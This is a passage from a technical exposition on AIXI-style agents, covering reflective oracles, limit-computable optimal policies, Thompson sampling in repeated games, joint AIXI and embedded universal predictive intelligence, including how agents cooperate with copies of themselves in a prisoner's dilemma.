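and asks whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal. An exactly optimal policy therefore needs only the oracle that the environments already use.

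This also explains why the proof that no AIXI is computable doesn't apply here. That proof uses an environment that can always predict the agent's next action. An environment with a reflective oracle can run a copy of the agent's policy, but if the policy is random, the copy may choose a different action.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. The resulting class of environments lies within $\Delta_2$ and includes every computable environment that never ends, as well as environments that contain other agents using the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the version of AIXI for this class has a randomized anytime algorithm. This holds for the exactly optimal agent, whereas for ordinary AIXI we know of an anytime algorithm only for ε-optimal agents.

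Wyeth and colleagues show that if all players in a known repeated game have suitable beliefs over the policies that use the oracle, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In matching pennies with strong discounting, both players end up choosing each side about half the time. They say the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and that their own proof provides one.

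In an unknown game, Bayesian players may explore too little. Both Leike's thesis and the later paper therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The resulting policies are limit-computable, and in every computable game, the probability that a player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1 for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

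These results require all players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for humans. Thompson sampling also needs initial weights that sum to 1 and that the oracle machine can approximate to any precision. AIXI's usual weights may sum to less than 1, in which case sampling can fail. The oracle also fills in all missing probability, so no environment in the class ever ends, and the agent cannot interpret missing probability as a chance of death.

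A further difficulty arises when two players stop at different stages of approximating the oracle. The proof uses a sequence of approximating tables, where the $k$-th table answers the first $k$ questions with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. The two players may therefore have different tables. The convergence theorem applies only to players who use the finished oracle, so we can't use it to determine how well these two would predict each other.

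### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter also study an agent that needs no oracle. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to actions and percepts together, as if a single program had produced both. With discounting, it has the same upper bounds as AIXI by the earlier horizon argument, so it has limit-computable ε-optimal policies.

But joint AIXI loses AIXI's guarantee of learning. In one simple environment, each percept repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the predicted probability of the correct percept does not converge to 1. Solomonoff's rescaling fixes this for deterministic environments, but whether it does so for random ones is an open problem. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so we don't know whether it would fail to learn.

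*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes that produce its own actions as well as its percepts. The hypotheses include all computable universes, and the agents can predict each other consistently. If the shared oracle is limit computable, the probabilities these universes assign should be limit computable too, since they come from programs that use the oracle.

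These agents no longer treat their actions as independent of other agents' actions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so the prior gives it more weight, and each agent expects similar agents to act alike. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent cooperates because it treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will too. The usual game-theoretic analysis takes the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defecting.

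Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This guarantee is weaker than Nash equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may be wrong. For example, an agent may keep cooperating because it believes that if it defected, the other player would too, even though the other player would have cooperated.
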